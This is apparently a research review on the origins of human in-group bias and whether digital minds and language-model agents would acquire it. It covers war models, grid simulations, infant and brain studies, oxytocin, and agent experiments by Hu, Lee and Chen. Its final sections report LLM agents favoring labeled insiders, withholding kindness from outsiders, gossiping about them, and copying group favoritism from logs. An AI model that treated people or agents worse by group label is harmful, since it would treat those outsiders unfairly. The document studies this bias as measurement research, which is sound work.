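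The least certain number in the calculation is λ, which nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. The death rates are uncertain too. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish a burial site that shows signs of violence, and they cannot always tell a raid from a murder within the group. On the other hand, many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton. In army surgeons' records from the American Indian Wars, fewer than a third of arrows struck bone.

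In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands and implications for the origins of war* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone individuals committed more than half of the killings. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group, or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. According to Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots*, Fry and Söderberg saw these findings as contradicting recent claims that mobile foragers regularly band together to attack other groups.

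Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that Fry and Söderberg had measured the share of killings that came from war, whereas his model depends on the share of all deaths that came from conflict between groups. Suppose that out of every 100 people in a society, 20 die in personal quarrels and 10 die in raids. Two-thirds of the killings are then personal, as Fry and Söderberg found, but raids still cause a tenth of all deaths. Bowles had estimated that same rate for the Tiwi of northern Australia, and his calculation shows that it would let a costly form of altruism spread.

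He also objected that the sample left out settled hunter-gatherers, some of whom were extremely violent, and made no use of archaeology. The societies in it were living under governments that tried to suppress fighting, in a period when the climate was much steadier than during the last ice age. Fry and Söderberg also did not count revenge killings and feuds as war, but in an evolutionary model the motive makes no difference if several members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another.

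Bowles is right that a large number of personal killings does not refute his model. But the sites behind his average vary widely. War accounted for 46 percent of deaths at one burial site in Nubia, in the Nile valley, 3 percent at another site nearby, and none at a site in Niger. These figures support his more modest claim that some groups fought enough, some of the time, that war could have affected human evolution, but they cannot establish that it did.

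Chimpanzees compete intensely with neighboring groups and do not raise their young cooperatively, whereas some people explain human cooperation by the need to raise children or find food together. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review article, concludes that the prerequisites of human parochial altruism were probably present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. People who think war is recent point instead to bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans and are not known to kill members of other groups. Glowacki observes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that both sides often use living apes and recent foragers to draw conclusions about ancestors nobody can observe.

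### Objections to the war model

In a 2014 review of the theory, Hannes Rusch identified two problems with how people interpret such models. Fighters may gain directly from war, in which case fighting is not purely altruistic. The models may also implicitly assume that group members are closely related. If so, much of what looks like sacrifice for a group could be sacrifice for relatives, which biologists can already explain. Choi and Bowles had anticipated the first problem by checking that their fighters would do better as another type, but that result depends on the death rates and rewards they chose.

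The second problem would make the theory less surprising for humans but more relevant to digital minds, because copies in a lineage are as closely related as possible from the start.

Rusch and three co-authors report a newer test in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025). They write that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible, but as critics of that version they are not neutral judges of how many agree with them. They consider it more promising to assume that people's preferences change through experience and learning, within a lifetime or a few generations.

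If that version is right, conflict should make people more altruistic toward their own group and more parochial. Böhm and colleagues tested this among the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who often fight their neighbors across the borders with Kenya and South Sudan. In the border area, 54 percent of participants had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16 percent in the interior. Participants in the border area were more altruistic toward other Nyangatom but no more parochial, perhaps because almost everyone in both places already favored the Nyangatom over the enemy. Americans were more parochial toward groups with which they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic toward their own.

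Each prediction therefore held in one place and failed in the other. The American participants' parochialism also varied depending on who the outsiders were. The original model does not allow this, because each agent in it is hostile either to every other group or to none.

*Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favours polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2022) presents a newer model in which four traits evolve together: helping to produce shared resources, willingness to raid, bravery in attack and bravery in defense. Raiding for resources favored lasting differences between individuals in how belligerent and brave they were, so a whole population need not become warlike. A lineage of digital minds could likewise contain a few raiders among many peaceful members, and a test of one randomly chosen copy could easily miss them.

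The version based on learning also requires less of digital minds than the genetic one. They would only have to keep learning during a conflict and adopt attitudes that seemed to help their side, and none would have to die or be replaced. A lineage could then become hostile in days, and might become peaceful again just as quickly if the conflict ended.

### Helping neighbors of the same color

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod produced in-group favoritism without any war in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Their agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join, so every square has four neighboring squares. Each agent has one of four colors and two rules, one for whether it helps neighbors of its own color and one for whether it helps neighbors of other colors. An agent can therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own color or only other colors. Hammond and Axelrod called agents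 that help only their own color ethnocentric.

The grid starts empty, and in every round one newcomer with random traits arrives on an empty square. Each agent begins the round with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. An agent that reproduces places a child on an empty square next to it, if there is one. The child inherits its parent's color and rules, but each trait has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating. Finally, every agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

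A blue agent with two blue neighbors and two red ones, all ethnocentric, receives help twice whatever its own strategy. If it is ethnocentric too, it also gives help twice, so its chance of reproducing is 12 − 2 + 6 = 16 percent. If it helps everyone, it gives help four times, and its chance is 14 percent. If it helps nobody, its chance is highest, at 18 percent. But its children settle beside it and are usually selfish as well. Once all its neighbors are selfish, its chance falls to 12 percent, whereas an ethnocentric agent surrounded by its own ethnocentric children has a 20 percent chance.

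Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times for 2,000 rounds each. Over the last 100 rounds, 76 percent of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25 percent expected if every strategy had done equally well. The result held when they halved or doubled the main parameters. When helping required an especially large sacrifice, cooperation depended on agents being able to tell the colors apart.

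Agents that helped everyone were the strongest competitors to ethnocentric agents. In *The Evolutionary Dominance of Ethnocentric Cooperation* (2013), Max Hartshorn, Artem Kaznatcheev and Thomas Shultz found that these generous agents sometimes led early on, while the grid had plenty of empty space. As it filled up, agents of different colors came into contact, and ethnocentric agents received help from generous agents of other colors without returning it.

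The agents could refuse to help but could not attack, so the model explains favoritism but not hostility. It depends on children staying near their parents, because a neighbor of the same color is then probably a relative with the same rules. If children moved away, agents could tell little from a neighbor's color about how it behaves, and selfish agents with the right color could get help from strangers.

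Digital minds would meet these conditions if new copies ran beside their originals and worked mainly with them, if they carried a visible sign of their lineage, and if those that received more help were copied more often. An office that hired Johns in blocks of fifty might qualify. A worldwide market in which any mind could work with any other would be a poor fit, unless lineages had signatures that outsiders could not forge, which would let a John recognize another John anywhere.

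### Helping where help comes back

In *Bounded Generalized Reciprocity* (1999), Toshio Yamagishi, Nobuhito Jin and Toko Kiyonari argued that people favor their own group because they expect favors to circulate within it. Ann helps Ben, and later Carla helps Ann. Nobody has to repay the person who helped them, but anyone known for refusing to help others may not get help the next time they need it. People therefore help insiders partly to protect their own reputations. They have little to gain from helping outsiders, who are not part of the exchange, and nothing to gain from hurting them.

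This explanation predicts that favoritism will disappear when people can't expect anything in return. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), David Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues repeated Tajfel's procedure but told some participants that they would receive a fixed payment, so their earnings didn't depend on how others treated them. These participants did not favor their own group. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune reported in 2008 that people dividing money gave more to an insider only if the insider would know that they shared a group. The pooled experiments of Balliet and colleagues showed a similar pattern, although some favoritism remained even when only one player knew that they shared a group.

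Yamagishi's account is less able to explain Tajfel's most striking result, that boys would give their own group less in order to put the other group further behind. A boy who expects favors from his own group has a reason to give its members as much as he can, but no obvious reason to sacrifice some of that to widen the gap. Some of the boys may have thought their group would admire them for winning by a large margin, but that is an extra assumption.

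The account applies to digital minds that depend on one another, deal with each other repeatedly, and learn how others have behaved, even if they have no feelings about the group. A copy of John that expected to be deleted within the hour would have no future of its own to protect, but it might still protect its lineage's reputation if customers judged all Johns by the behavior of each one.

Favoritism arises here because the exchange is limited to the group. If Johns see only how a mind has treated other Johns, a John can cheat a Mary and keep the help of other Johns. But if every mind can consult a shared record of how all minds have treated each other, a John who cheats a Mary may lose their help as well. Designers could reduce this favoritism by making reputations public across groups, without changing the minds themselves. They would have to prevent false entries, or a faction could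 damage its rivals by filling the record with invented complaints.

### Keeping track of alliances

People may also have evolved to notice who is on whose side. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *Can Race Be Erased?* (2001) that this would explain why people sort each other by race. Early humans traveled on foot and would rarely have met anyone from a population that looked very different, so a special ability to detect race had little opportunity to evolve. But they lived among shifting alliances, and mistaking an enemy for a friend could be fatal. People would therefore notice any visible feature that predicts whom someone will support, such as skin color in a society divided by race.

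Kurzban and colleagues tested this by studying memory errors. Participants saw photographs of young men from two rival basketball teams, each with black and white players, paired with sentences from an argument between the teams. In a surprise test later, they had to match each sentence to its speaker. Participants who confused players of the same race more often than players of different races must have noticed and remembered race, and the same reasoning applies to team membership if they confused teammates more often than opponents.

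When the players dressed alike and only their words revealed their team, participants sorted them strongly by race and weakly by team. When the teams wore shirts of different colors, less than four minutes with the photographs was enough to sharply increase sorting by team and reduce sorting by race. Sorting by sex was much harder to weaken, as one would expect if the mind tracks sex for its own sake and race only as a clue to alliances.

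The experiment measured how people sorted others in memory, not how much they disliked them. But it suggests that the human brain has no fixed list of enemies. An emulation would start with a habit of looking for alliances and would learn from its surroundings which signs indicate them. If Johns usually sided with Johns, the emulation would soon treat lineage as a sign of alliance. If teams regularly mixed Johns and Marys and competed against other mixed teams, it might pay more attention to team membership.

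Other digital minds would need this ability only if they had to predict who would support whom as alliances changed. A program that negotiates with many others would have to do this. A good general learner would discover that allies behave alike, so nobody would have to build in a special circuit.

### Copying a successful neighbor's prejudice

Some researchers have asked how little intelligence group bias requires. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), Roger Whitaker, Gualtiero Colombo and David Rand simulated agents that considered each other's reputations before donating to one another. Each agent also had a level of prejudice against outsiders, and agents with the same level recognized each other by it and formed a group. Agents occasionally copied the behavior of others that were earning more.

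Prejudice and cooperation grew together, and agents cooperated mainly with insiders. An agent surrounded by prejudiced neighbors gains little by being generous to all of them, so copying whoever is doing best can spread prejudice even if everyone would do better without it. Three kinds of diversity affected the outcome: how much agents dealt with outsiders, how much they learned from outsiders, and the number of separate subpopulations. With more subpopulations, unprejudiced groups could cooperate with each other and were harder to exploit.

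Whitaker suggested that autonomous machines that can recognize and copy discrimination could become prejudiced in the same way. For this to happen, digital minds would have to see how others treat outsiders, judge success by short-term earnings, and copy mostly from their own group. A company that updated its negotiating agents every night from the day's highest earners would nearly meet all these conditions. The company could reduce the risk by also drawing on other companies' agents, though few companies would want to share them.

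In-group bias may not even require copying or visible groups. Swarm robots are normally cooperative and do not tell one another apart. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) had a swarm search for resources and play a communication game. The researchers let each robot remember individual partners and become more or less willing to interact with each one depending on how their earlier interactions had gone. The robots had no colors, labels or assigned teams.

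In-group bias appeared anyway. Perhaps two robots that happen to meet and do well together seek each other out again, which leaves them less time for the other robots. Chance meetings like this can build up into circles of regular partners. The bias persisted when Miletitch and Raviv varied the size of the robots' memories, how quickly those memories faded, the size of the group, how sociable the robots were at the start, and how widely the resources were spread.

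This was only a preference for familiar partners, which is very different from war, but of all the explanations it requires the least of digital minds. Any mind that uses its memories of past partners to choose new ones or return to old ones could develop such a bias. Whether the partners it preferred shared a lineage would depend partly on how its memory was organized. A mind that kept a separate record for each John might come to prefer three particular Johns and two Marys, while one that kept a single record for all Johns could stop trusting every John after one broke a promise.

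## Which parts of the brain a digital mind would have to copy

Engineers who copy only part of a brain need to know what produces group bias. If people are born with a drive to favor insiders or to enjoy an outsider's pain, some part of the brain supplies that drive, and engineers can leave that part out. But people may instead learn group bias with the same general ability that lets them learn to read. Leaving out a part would then help much less, because any mind that learned as well as people do could pick up the bias from the society around it.

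### What babies prefer

A bias is more likely to be inborn if it appears before a child has had much chance to learn it. Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues looked for one in babies of 9 and 14 months (*Not Like Me = Bad*, 2013). Each baby chose between graham crackers and green beans, then saw two rabbit puppets taste both foods. One rabbit shared the baby's taste and the other had the opposite taste. One of the rabbits then played with a ball and dropped it. One dog puppet gave the ball back, and another ran away with it. Finally, an experimenter who didn't know which dog had returned the ball held out both dogs and recorded which one the baby reached for.

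When the rabbit shared the baby's taste, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds and all 8 fourteen-month-olds reached for the helpful dog. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, 13 of 16 nine-month-olds and all 8 fourteen-month-olds reached for the thief.

A baby who picks the thief over the helper may like the thief or may only dislike the helper. In a second experiment, 128 babies therefore chose between one of these characters and a neutral puppet, which had neither helped nor harmed anyone. When the victim had the opposite taste to the baby's, 15 of 16 fourteen-month-olds preferred the thief to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. The nine-month-olds did not show this pattern.

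The older babies seemed to approve of harm to somebody unlike them, which is close to out-group hostility, although they harmed nobody themselves and gave up nothing. They may have enjoyed the rabbit's loss. Hamlin and colleagues also suggest that a baby might take the theft as a sign that the thief dislikes the rabbit too and could be a friend. They point out that the babies only had to judge individuals, so the experiment doesn't show that the babies thought in terms of groups.

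Attempts to repeat related experiments have often failed. *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others* (Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2019) tested the simpler claim that babies prefer a puppet that shares their taste. In the original 2012 experiment, 84 percent of babies who had first chosen their own food preferred that puppet. In the 2019 group that followed this procedure most closely, only 6 of 12 did. The 2019 study also asked each baby to choose several times. In its first experiment, 15 of 20 babies reached toward the same side at least four times out of five, whichever puppet was there.

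Two other studies found no preference for helpers among babies. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 567 babies in 37 laboratories. The babies watched a show in which one character helps another up a hill and a third pushes it down. Of these babies, 49.34 percent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but only 16 of 32 babies chose the helper.

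Some evidence also supports Hamlin's side. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helper in a show with a dropped ball, much like the one from 2013. Woo and colleagues also cite pooled analyses that still find a preference for helpers despite the failed replications. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) explain that the result from the 37 laboratories is hard to interpret because babies may have no preference for helpers, the hill show may be a poor way to detect one, or the pandemic may have affected the babies.

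None of these later studies tested whether babies like individuals who harm someone unlike the baby. The evidence that they do comes mainly from the 2013 experiments, which compared groups of 8 or 16 babies, and it is too weak to establish an inborn drive.

A bias can appear very early in life and still be learned. According to *Who spoke that language?*, newborns whose mothers speak one language prefer that language, while newborns of bilingual mothers can tell both of their mothers' languages apart but prefer neither. Experience has a similar effect on face recognition. Three-month-old babies can tell faces of other races apart, but they lose this ability by nine months.

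*Mapping Research on Early Ethnic‐Racial Awareness Development Among Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 review, counted 144 studies that showed young children faces or played them speech from their own group. In 100 of them, the children preferred what was familiar, which they usually showed by looking at it longer. In 17, they were more interested in the unfamiliar. But looking longer at a familiar face is very different from wishing a stranger harm.

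By the age of three, children favor even an arbitrary group that an adult has just put them in, as *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* notes. They can't have learned to prefer that group, but their families and playmates may have already taught them that groups matter. Older children also respond to what they are told. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* cites an experiment in which Swiss second-graders followed suggested rules for sharing with members of their own group and outsiders, as long as the rules were fair.

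### What brain scans show

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment in which Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned devoted baseball fans as they watched plays by their favorite team, its rival and neutral teams. The fans enjoyed seeing their team succeed against the rival and seeing the rival fail against a neutral team. Both outcomes increased activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward.

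Soccer fans show something similar when they see a rival's supporters in pain, according to *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*. In the 2013 paper's own experiment, nineteen Jewish men watched likeable people and neo-Nazis receive a painful injection. Seeing the neo-Nazis in pain changed activity in brain regions associated with both reward and physical pain, so the men's reaction was probably more complicated than simple pleasure.

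An outsider's pain can also produce a weaker reaction than an insider's. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a 2022 review, describes a study that recorded electrical brain activity in Chinese men. One signal increased when the men saw Asian faces in pain but not when they saw white faces in pain.

These findings fit the idea that the brain can turn another person's suffering into a reward, or ignore it, but they don't show that the drive to do so is inborn. The striatum responds to many things that people have learned to value, and fans have to learn which baseball team they want to lose. In Byrnes's two-part account, the striatum belongs to the part of the brain that learns. Activity there is evidence that a rival's failure has become rewarding, but the cause could be an innate circuit or years of following baseball.

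People can enjoy an outsider's misfortune without years of rivalry, however. In *Your Pain Pleases Others*, a 2024 set of experiments, college students took more pleasure in outsiders' misfortunes than in insiders', even though the groups were new and the students were strangers. But the students had grown up among teams and cliques, so they could have been applying what they had already learned about groups in general.

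Researchers would have to switch off a particular circuit to find out whether hostility needs it. They can rarely do that to a living person, but they could do it to an emulation.

### Oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone made in the hypothalamus, is involved in reproduction and social bonding and also acts as a signal within the brain. In 2010, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave people either oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray and had them play economic games, including Halevy's game with its separate pools for helping insiders and harming outsiders. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism*, a 2015 review, reports that across three experiments, oxytocin made people more trusting and generous toward their own group but no more hateful toward the other.

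According to *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* (2014), De Dreu's 2011 experiments also found that oxytocin increased bias in moral dilemmas and in judgments about other people's emotions, mainly by making participants favor insiders. Dutch participants who took it liked Dutch people more, but their feelings about Germans did not change.

Oxytocin may still make people less cooperative with outsiders when their own side is at risk. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012) varied how much the other group's choices could hurt the player and how much they could hurt his teammates. Men who had taken oxytocin were more willing to act against the other group to protect vulnerable teammates. This resembles the greater effort that defenders made in De Dreu's 2016 conflict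 game.

Other experiments contradict this account. In one, oxytocin increased empathy for the pain of out-group members, and in another it increased cooperation with both in-group and out-group members. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* (2018) reports that the body's own oxytocin removed favoritism when participants took another person's perspective.

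Many of these oxytocin results may be flukes. *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* (Quintana, 2020) examined 107 studies and found an average statistical power of 12.2 percent, which means that a typical study would detect a real effect only about one time in eight. The effects that such studies do report are more likely than usual to be false or exaggerated. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a critical review from 2022, adds that the amount of sprayed oxytocin that reaches the brain varies, and that journals are reluctant to publish studies that find no effect. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) could not reproduce the hormone's well-known effect on trust, though it did not rule out a small real effect.

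Engineers should not expect to turn tribalism on or off by including or leaving out oxytocin. If De Dreu's early results were right, a digital mind without it would be less devoted to its own group and no kinder to outsiders.

### Inborn readiness and learned enemies

People clearly learn who the outsiders are, as the newborns' language preferences and the alliance-tracking experiment both suggest.

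The tendency to divide people into sides may be partly inborn. Three-year-olds and adults identify with new groups almost immediately, which is easier to explain if the brain is prepared to do so, though a good general learner might do the same without that preparation.

The evidence for an inborn pleasure in harming outsiders is weaker. It consists mainly of the 2013 experiments with babies and the rodent studies of the hypothalamus that Byrnes cites. The rodent studies make such a drive plausible but don't show that the human version depends on group membership.

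### Five designs

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what engineers take from the brain and what they supply themselves:

| Design | What engineers take from the brain | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | Everything that affects behavior | The computer and a real or virtual body |
| Partial emulation | The deep structures that supply drives, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem | A learning system |
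| Cortex-like learner | The way the cortex learns | The drives |
| Brain-like hardware | The way neurons pass signals | All the software |
| Brain-trained predictor | Records of brain activity or behavior | The model and its training |

No one has emulated a human brain, in whole or in part, and no one yet knows how to write human-like social drives for a learning system that works like the cortex. The tests below are only proposals for those designs. Brain-like chips and models that predict brain activity exist, but neither is a digital mind modeled on a human brain.

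A full emulation would copy the original person's group bias along with his drives and everything he had learned, including which groups he dislikes. This is fairly certain, because an emulation without his group bias would have failed to reproduce his behavior. The main doubt is what engineers might leave out. Most of today's brain models omit neuromodulators, the group of chemicals that includes oxytocin. An emulation that omitted them might have an altered personality, with different loyalties from the original's.

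To test an emulation, engineers could have the person play Halevy's game before the scan, once in calm conditions and once while competing with a rival group. The emulation would then play the same games. Engineers could also run an experiment that is impossible with a human. They could start a thousand copies from one saved state, vary each copy's morning slightly, and tell half of them that a rival lineage was about to take their servers. If many more of the threatened copies contributed to the pool that harms the other group, the emulation would have the human readiness to turn hostile under threat.

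A partial emulation might combine a copied hypothalamus and brainstem with an artificial learning system. The mind would inherit any innate drive toward hostility from the copied parts, but it would have to learn whom to direct it at, possibly from its first employer. This deserves moderate confidence at best, because it depends on whether Byrnes is right about where the drives are. The copied circuits might also fail to work with an unfamiliar learning system, or never respond to minds without faces or voices.

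Researchers could silence the cells that seem to produce the hostile reward in one copy, leave them active in another, and have both copies face the same rival. If the edited copy stopped giving up resources to harm outsiders but still helped its teammates, those cells would be a cause of the hostility, and designers could leave them out. If the two copies behaved alike, the hostility would probably come from other cells or from what the copies had learned.

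A digital mind built as a cortex-like learner could acquire group bias only by learning, provided that the engineers started with an untrained system and did not add a hostile drive. If they copied an adult's cortex instead, they would also copy that adult's learned loyalties. The mind seems likely to prefer familiar partners, as newborns prefer a familiar language. Hostility is much harder to predict, because it would depend on which drives the engineers chose and on whether the mind's companions rewarded hostility.

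Engineers could raise identical learners in different conditions, some only with copies of themselves, some in mixed teams, and some in the middle of a feud. Each learner would then get a chance to harm a stranger, first when it would lose nothing by doing so and later when it would have to give something up. If only the learners raised amid the feud harmed the stranger, they had learned their hostility. If all of them did, the engineers would need to change the learners' drives and repeat the test.

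Running a digital mind on brain-like hardware would not give it group bias. Some computer chips imitate neurons by sending brief pulses, largely to save electricity. A program that had learned to be partisan from human text would be just as partisan on an ordinary chip as on one of these. This is about as certain as anything in the comparison, and it is easy to check by running the same trained program on both kinds of chip with the same inputs. Its choices should match, apart from small rounding errors.

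A system trained to predict human brain activity or behavior would learn about group bias from its training data. To predict a fan's reaction when a rival team strikes out, it would need some representation of his loyalty. But it could predict the bias without sharing it, as a bookmaker can predict a fan's joy without supporting his team. The bias would affect the system's actions only if somebody used its predictions to choose them, for example by having it do what a typical person would do. Language-model agents work in a related way, since their models first learned to predict human text.

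Such a system would probably reproduce ordinary favoritism well, because the records would contain many examples of it. Its behavior under a serious threat would be much less certain, because experiments rarely include people who are under attack. It would also be unclear which group the system would treat as its own, since a person's records might show loyalty to his country and the system would not have one.

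Engineers could test a system that learned to imitate people from records by giving it groups that don't appear in those records, such as two lineages with invented names. If the system favored its assigned lineage and gave up resources to harm the other, it would have learned a general pattern rather than just a list of human rivalries. Engineers could then have it predict an unusually fair-minded person instead of a typical one. If the hostility disappeared, it probably came from the person being imitated, and the system's owner could change that behavior by choosing a different person.

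## Whether today's AI agents take sides

Language-model agents contain no copied brain parts, so they can show whether a mind picks up group bias through learning alone. Researchers test this by assigning agents to groups with invented names and watching whom they help.

### Sentences about "us" and "them"

An early test measured bias in what models wrote rather than in how they acted. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had each of 56 models write two thousand sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classed each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are". If half of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 66 percent of its "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 2.15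 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Web text written by people showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.68 and 1.69 respectively.

Hu and colleagues then trained some smaller models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The ratio for negative "They are" sentences rose from 1.82 to 6.5, and that for positive "We are" sentences from 1.86 to 4.6. But when they removed both the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets before training, the model ended up about as biased as it had been originally, or less. This is good evidence that the bias came from the text and that developers can filter some of it out.

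Hu and colleagues' 2025 version extended the test to 77 models. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, consumer chatbots that developers had tuned with human feedback were less hostile than untuned models. The people who talked to these chatbots were less restrained, and their own "They are" sentences were 158 percent more likely to be negative.

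Many of these models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, are now obsolete, and their sentences cannot show how they would treat anybody.

### Twenty agents and two labels

In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) simulated groups of 20 agents running on the same model, ten labeled Kappa and ten labeled Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticize, or gossip about a third agent. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment raised the trust between two agents by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and criticism lowered it by 0.15. The agents saw their current scores before choosing an action. Lee ran each condition 20 times with each of six models.

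When Lee let agents see their partner's group label, all six models treated members of their own group better, and by the end they trusted them more than outsiders by 0.014 to 0.100. Agents trusted both groups equally when the label was hidden. In one run, an agent from the Kappa group with the personality "diplomatic and fair" met a member of the Tilon group and then another Kappa. It trusted both at exactly 0.5, but it gave the Tilon a neutral greeting and the Kappa a compliment.

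Agents did not criticize or gossip more when they could see the labels. They discriminated by withholding kindness, which an auditor who counted only hostile actions would have missed. However, they did not always favor insiders. With the model Falcon, trust in insiders was 0.670 whether or not the labels were visible, while trust in outsiders fell from 0.672 to 0.624 when they were. By the test that Balliet and colleagues applied to humans, Falcon treated outsiders worse than strangers of unknown group and treated insiders no better, though it was cool toward outsiders rather than aggressive.

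Lee then let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The boys at Robbers Cave became hostile to each other when they had to compete for prizes, and Lee expected that scarcity would at least not weaken the bias. Instead, the average trust gap shrank in all six models. It fell from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 in Llama, but barely changed in Falcon and Gemma.

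One explanation is that the agents were not competing, since each had its own ration and neither group could gain from the other's loss. The ration also blocked some of the actions through which agents had shown favoritism, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama hardly ever used the rationed actions. Llama complimented its partners about 93 percent of the time, up from 85 percent, which left it less room to treat outsiders differently.

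In another version, Lee told the agents outright that their groups were rivals. Llama, Mistral and Gemma responded by complimenting almost everybody, and their bias nearly disappeared. Qwen3 began to gossip and disproportionately targeted outsiders, the closest these simulations came to out-group hostility.

### When giving costs something

An agent gives up nothing when it offers a compliment. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) points out that agents also gave up nothing by favoring their group in every published minimal-group experiment on language models that she could find. In Lee's second 2026 study, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, for example, agents assigned to arbitrary groups favored their own group when they divided points once. Like the boys in Tajfel's experiments, they could not have kept the points for themselves.

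Chen built societies that usually had eight agents in two groups, with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent had a written log of what it had given and received that showed everyone's group. Chen then gave the agents separate choices, each without any memory of the last. She measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to an insider minus the points it gave to an outsider. The experiments covered about 4,400 societies, fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

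In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked. Chen also tested agents that could see the group labels but had no log, to separate the effect of the label from that of history.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone produced 6.2 points of favoritism in the free version, and ten rounds of history added only 0.4. In the costly version, the label produced 1.8 points and history added 3.8. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the free version. The median effect across those twelve fell from about 6 points in the free version to about 2 in the costly one. History added between 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of the 15 models.

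These figures somewhat exaggerate how much the cost weakened the bias, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In one test of the costly version, the agent kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If it had no other bias, it gave roughly 4.3 points to the insider and 1.7 to the outsider, so the insider received about 72 percent of the points given away, compared with about 81 percent in the free version.

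The same problem affects the history effect, since agents with a history usually gave away more. If an agent first gives 3 points to an insider and 1 to an outsider, and later gives 7.5 and 2.5, its favoritism rises from 2 points to 5 even though the proportions stay the same. But the increase in giving cannot explain all of the effect, because several models ended up giving only to insiders, which they had not done on the basis of the label alone.

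The history effect grew as Chen increased the number of rounds from 0 to 20, though in some models it reached its ceiling after two. It also extended to newcomers the agent had never met, as long as they had a group label. In societies with three agents in one group and nine in the other, history affected the minority (5.8 points) more than the majority (4.3 points).

### What agents copy from their group

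An agent might favor its group after ten rounds because it has become attached to the group, because particular members have been generous to it, or because it is copying what everyone does. Chen separated these explanations by writing the logs herself, so she controlled everything an agent had seen. The table shows favoritism in points for six of the eighteen models. Negative numbers mean the agent favored the outsider.

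| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | The agent's group favored the other | Each group favored itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
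| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After seeing a history of even-handed choices, agents on every model showed favoritism of between 0 and 1.6 points. When they had seen their own group favor the other group, they did the same, again on every model. A change in how many points agents kept could make favoritism larger or smaller but could not reverse it, so this reversal is much stronger evidence than the comparison between the free and costly versions. Chen concludes that the agents conform to a group norm, meaning what their group has repeatedly done.

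The last column covers cases where the norm conflicts with an individual's record. Eleven of the OpenAI models, generally the stronger ones, gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider. The four smallest still favored the insider.

Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points equally in live societies, where the history consisted of the agents' own choices. Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did so in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet readily copied favoritism when Chen's invented logs contained it, which a test using only live societies could have missed. Astra's agents stayed fair in the live societies because they all began with an even split and so never saw any other norm.

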